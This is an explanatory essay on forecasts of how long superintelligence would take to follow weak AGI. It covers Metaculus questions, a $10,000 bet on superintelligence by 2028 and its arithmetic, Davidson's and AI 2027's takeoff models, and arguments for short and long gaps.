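In August 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander used a Metaculus forecast to argue that it is pointless to plan for 2100. His Astral Codex Ten post *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* responds to people who fear that falling birth rates will badly weaken some countries by the end of the century. After eight ordinary objections, Alexander gives what he calls his real argument, that 2100 is "not a real year". He expects a technological singularity before then, meaning a change so deep that it isn't worth speculating about what follows. He saw only a 5–10% chance that neither AI nor genetic engineering for intelligence would cause one.

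According to *Superintelligence*, the post cited Metaculus forecasts of AGI in 2029 and superintelligence 41 months later. The 2029 date fits the forecast for weak AGI, because the median for strong AGI that summer was 2036 or later. The 41 months probably come from casens's question, since every known median for Barnett's oracle question has been below 29 months.

The forecasts on either question would support the conclusion about 2100. Even a gap ten times as long, starting in 2029, would end in the 2060s. Over such a long period, the tail of the forecast matters most, and in late 2024 forecasters gave a 10.7% probability to a gap of more than fifty years, close to Alexander's own 5–10%.

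Alexander's next use of Metaculus is harder to defend. In 2023, discussing the previous year's existential risk tournament, which had no question about superintelligence, he wrote that Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence "very shortly after human-level intelligence". The published medians are two to four years after weak AGI, with a good chance of more than ten, which is not obviously "very shortly", though the time from human-level AI should be shorter. He added that the best models he had seen agreed with Metaculus. But many of the forecasters have probably read those models, so the agreement may not be independent evidence.

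Some people decline to use the questions. In 2026 Vasco Grilo asked an AI safety researcher for a median estimate of the time from weak AGI to superintelligence. The researcher, who put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, would not give one because the answer might depend on small details of the definitions.

### A bet on superintelligence by 2028

In January 2025, Grilo offered to bet $10,000 against anyone who expected superintelligence much sooner than most AI researchers do. In a large survey of those researchers, the median expert gave a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048 and an 80% chance that they would be by 2103.

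If casens's question resolves unambiguously by the end of 2028, Grilo pays $10,000 the following month. If it does not resolve by then, the other side pays Grilo the same amount in January 2029. The sum rises with US consumer prices from January 2025. Grilo plans to donate any profit to animal welfare organisations.

The bet uses the question's definition of superintelligent AI but is about the date it arrives rather than the time between weak AGI and superintelligence. Grilo says the terms are fair to a person whose median date is the end of 2028. Someone who expects weak AGI in 2040 and superintelligence a week later should therefore refuse the bet, despite believing in an extremely fast takeoff. Anyone who shares the Metaculus community's view should also refuse, because the community's medians have pointed to 2030 or later.

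A commenter called Pivocajs objected that many people with short timelines also expect superintelligence to be a disaster. If it comes by 2028, they win $10,000 but are dead, and if it doesn't, they have to pay. Grilo replied that a later deadline could make up for this. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence arrives before the deadline, and *q* the probability that the winner then gets paid. The expected profit for each dollar staked is

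*pq* − (1 − *p*)

if Grilo is certain to be paid in the other case. Suppose *q* is 80%. With the deadline at the bettor's median date, *p* is 50% and the bettor expects to lose 10 cents per dollar. Grilo's example moves the deadline to the date by which the bettor thinks superintelligence is 60% likely. The result is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08, an expected profit of $800 on the $10,000.

The bet works only for moderate pessimists, as Grilo accepts. The bettor breaks even when *p*, the probability of superintelligence by the deadline, equals 1/(1 + *q*), where *q* is the chance of being paid after winning. Someone who puts *q* at 20% therefore needs a deadline by which superintelligence is 83% likely, which could be decades away even for a person who expects AGI soon. The same formula applies if *q* is instead the value of the money after superintelligence arrives, relative to its value otherwise.

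Pivocajs suggested that Grilo pay first and get the money back with a profit in 2029 if the world still exists. Grilo had already made such a bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, putting up €10,000 in 2024 for a return of €20,000 in early 2028. Allowing 5% a year for the wait, Grilo needed to receive only about 60% of the €20,000 for the bet to be worthwhile. Paying first means that the person betting on extinction doesn't have to collect after it happens, and because that bet is about extinction, it doesn't require a definition of superintelligence.

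The vagueness of weak AGI could prevent the bet from being settled, even though the bet is about the date of superintelligence. fergusq pointed out that the terms require the question to resolve unambiguously, and that Metaculus might be unable to measure an interval whose start is disputed. Grilo replied that an ambiguous resolution is neutral because no money changes hands, and that larger stakes could make up for the lower expected value.

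fergusq has the better of this exchange. An ambiguous resolution would be neutral if it were equally likely whether or not superintelligence had arrived. But a dispute over the start of the interval is most likely to matter once there is an end to measure to, so it mainly cancels bets that Grilo would have lost. In the 60%/80% example, suppose Metaculus annuls the question in one fifth of the cases where superintelligence arrives in time. The bettor's expected profit becomes 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.016, and the gain of $800 turns into a loss of $160.

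The person betting on superintelligence also loses if Metaculus shuts down before 2029 or recognises the system too late. Grilo was willing to cancel the bet if Metaculus changed the criteria, unless both sides wanted to continue, but that does not cover a shutdown or late recognition.

Grilo had proposed similar bets to several prominent people worried about AI, but none accepted. Grilo thought the most likely reason was that they don't really believe in short timelines. The refusals are weak evidence for that, because a person could sincerely expect superintelligence in 2028 and still turn down the bet because of the payment risk, the wording, or a preference for donating the money to AI safety now.

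### The same gap from different starting points

Researchers and bloggers have published their own estimates of the gap, but few start it at weak AGI. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a 2023 post based on work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson models AI capabilities as rising continuously with the computing power used in training. He starts the gap at AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and guesses that AI far better than humans at nearly all of them would follow in 1 to 12 months.

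Measuring the same takeoff from an earlier starting point makes the gap to superintelligence several times longer. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) reports that Davidson expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. On that forecast, superintelligence arrives three to four years after the 20% mark.

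*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, has AI pass several milestones within months of each other in 2027, as AI takes over AI research. Its supporting *Takeoff Forecast* puts a superintelligent AI researcher, one far better than any human at AI research, in November 2027, and AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task in April 2028. The range for the second date runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The AI Futures Project has since moved to later timelines.

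Alexander published his own estimates in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His median is four years from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though a different system may excel in each field. He gives a median of ten years for AI that could advance technology by a century in a single year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories.

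| Estimate | Start | End | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent-AI question, second half of 2026 | weak AGI | matches the best humans at any task, including physical ones | median 28 months |
| Oracle question, early 2026 | weak AGI | superintelligent oracle | median 29 months |
| Davidson | nearly all cognitive tasks at professional level | far beyond humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | 1–12 months |
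| AI 2027 | superintelligent AI researcher | much better than the best human at every cognitive task | about 5 months between central dates |
| Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | above top geniuses in 90% of fields | median 4 years |
| Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | a century of technology in one year | median 10 years |

Alexander's median of four years differs from the 28 months on Metaculus by more than the numbers suggest, because his period starts when AI can do 90% of knowledge work and the Metaculus period starts at weak AGI. Suppose weak AGI arrives in January 2027 and AI that can do 90% of knowledge work arrives in January 2029. The Metaculus forecast would then put superintelligence in May 2029, four months after the second milestone. Alexander's median would put it in January 2033, six years after weak AGI.

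The two-year delay in this example is invented, but weak AGI does look easier to reach than Alexander's threshold. He gave AI only a 25% chance of reaching that threshold by 2027, although models could already do at least three of the four weak AGI tests. The comparison would change if Metaculus recognised weak AGI very late, because the forecast interval might then start after AI could do most jobs.

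The endpoints make the Metaculus forecast look even faster, because casens requires physical skills such as cooking and football, which Alexander's four-year estimate leaves out. But casens's AI only has to equal the best humans, while Alexander's has to be obviously smarter.

He has also become less sure of a fast transformation. He expects AGI around 2034, and now gives a 25% chance that AI able to produce a century of technology in a year will take more than fifty years to follow. An ordinary world in 2100 is therefore harder to dismiss than it was in his 2022 post.

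### Why the gap might be short

The main argument for a short gap is that AI will speed up AI research. Algorithmic efficiency is roughly the capability that developers get from a given amount of computing power. It was doubling about once a year when Davidson made the 1-to-12-month estimate. Davidson expects AGI to multiply the research effort on software more than tenfold. If progress also sped up tenfold, efficiency would double about every five weeks. That would be ten doublings in a year, or a thousandfold improvement.

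AI 2027 uses a similar calculation. It estimates that humans working alone on software would need 95 years to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence, and that such an AI researcher would make progress 250 times as fast. Dividing 95 years by 250 gives about four and a half months. But the 80% interval for the human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years, so the same division gives anything from three and a half days to four thousand years. The calculation explains how the gap could be very short, but it hardly narrows down how long it will be.

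Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, have debated how suddenly this feedback would begin. *Superintelligence* reproduces Alexander's account of their exchange. Yudkowsky imagines minds that run a million times as fast as ours and asks why they would still need a year and a half to design the next generation of computer chips. At that speed, a year and a half of thinking takes 47 seconds. Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, so progress should speed up gradually.

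Yudkowsky answers that "before" could mean days instead of years, and compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but if each is 1.001 times the size, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. Alexander doubts the comparison because nothing in AI corresponds to the loss of neutrons. An AI that makes only small improvements to itself still keeps those improvements.

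The key question is whether each improvement takes more or less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's research ability takes six months. The first five doublings take less than a year in total if each takes half as long as the one before, but more than six and a half years if each takes one and a half times as long. The AI improves itself in both cases, so evidence that AI helps with AI research is not enough to answer the question.

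Alexander also argues from past progress. In many fields AI went from worse than a child to expert level in a few years, and the distance from an expert to a genius is smaller. In chess and Go, programs took a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. These games may be unusually favourable cases, though, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the result is always clear.

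### Why it might be long

Judging by science in general, improvements get harder to find. In an Astral Codex Ten post on population, Alexander estimated that the world needs about ten times as many researchers each century to keep discoveries coming at the same rate. AI could supply far more than that, and much faster than population growth can, but the AI researchers would have to share the available computing power, which they need to train models to test their ideas. Alexander says that nobody knows how fast progress is when there is far more talent than computing power, and that it could almost stop or accelerate enormously. He also expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028.

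Training data may run short too. A model can learn to write like a good lawyer from what good lawyers have written, but there are no examples of writing better than the best humans can produce. The shortage should matter less in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, than in psychotherapy or fiction.

AI's skills are also uneven. A system may beat an expert in a contest because it is far superhuman in some respects, but still be foolish in others. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model that gets distracted and forgets the problem it is working on. Genius may require a large set of skills with no such weak points, and casens's definition is especially strict about this, since an AI doesn't qualify if there is even one task it can't learn in a week.

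The last obstacle is the time it takes to build and spread physical technology. New technology usually depends on many people tinkering with the current generation of tools. If each generation takes more than a year to build and spread, no amount of intelligence can fit a hundred generations into one year. Alexander counters that technology already advances many orders of magnitude faster than it did six thousand years ago, so large accelerations are possible.

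This obstacle should delay the superintelligent AI much more than the oracle, yet the two medians were close in early 2026. Either most forecasters expect AI to solve robotics quickly, or they are not taking it into account.

People at the research institute Epoch are among the best-known sceptics of a fast takeoff. Alexander calls them the smartest people he knows of with late timelines, and says they don't expect strong superintelligence soon. He first attributed this mainly to their belief that AI will spread slowly through the economy, then noted that someone from Epoch had rejected that explanation. Slow adoption would be a poor reason to expect a long gap, because a superintelligence could exist in a laboratory long before most companies used it. Another critic of Davidson's estimate expects a somewhat longer gap because security and coordination will take up more time as AI becomes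 strategically important, but gives no number.

### Forecasting without a base rate

A more basic objection is that no crowd can forecast such a gap without a base rate, a record of how similar events turned out. In a forum argument about the Metaculus AI forecasts, one critic said nobody had shown that crowd forecasts work over such long periods, especially for events without a base rate. The forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere likewise warns in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

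A defender of Metaculus in the forum argument replied that the alternatives are worse. The defender trusted their own judgement over Metaculus on subjects they had thought through, but on unfamiliar subjects would choose Metaculus over a Twitter feed or a newspaper column. The critic answered that if all three are pure noise, they are equally worthless, however honest the forecasters are. The defender responded that careful thought must have some value, because the people who were already discussing in 2018 and 2019 whether predicting text might lead to general intelligence had foreseen the course of AI better than most.

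The defender is right that forecasters can have information without a base rate. But the example is about the path to AGI, where forecasters can compare their expectations with new models every few months. They get much less feedback about what happens after AGI. The success of a few well-informed people also doesn't show that the median of a few hundred volunteers is accurate.

Metaculus forecasts of the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence are weak evidence, but they can still deserve some weight. When Epoch combined several judgement-based forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, it gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23, less than the forecasting group Samotsvety but more than several well-known individual researchers. The case for giving Metaculus that much weight on the gap is weaker, because far fewer people have forecast it.

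The main alternatives to the Metaculus forecasts of the gap are explicit models such as Davidson's. A reader who thinks that AI will speed up research fivefold instead of tenfold can change that number and see how the forecast changes, whereas a Metaculus median comes with no reasoning to correct. But the models also depend on judgement. In December 2025, the AI 2027 takeoff forecast gained a disclaimer acknowledging that it relied substantially on intuition and was highly uncertain.
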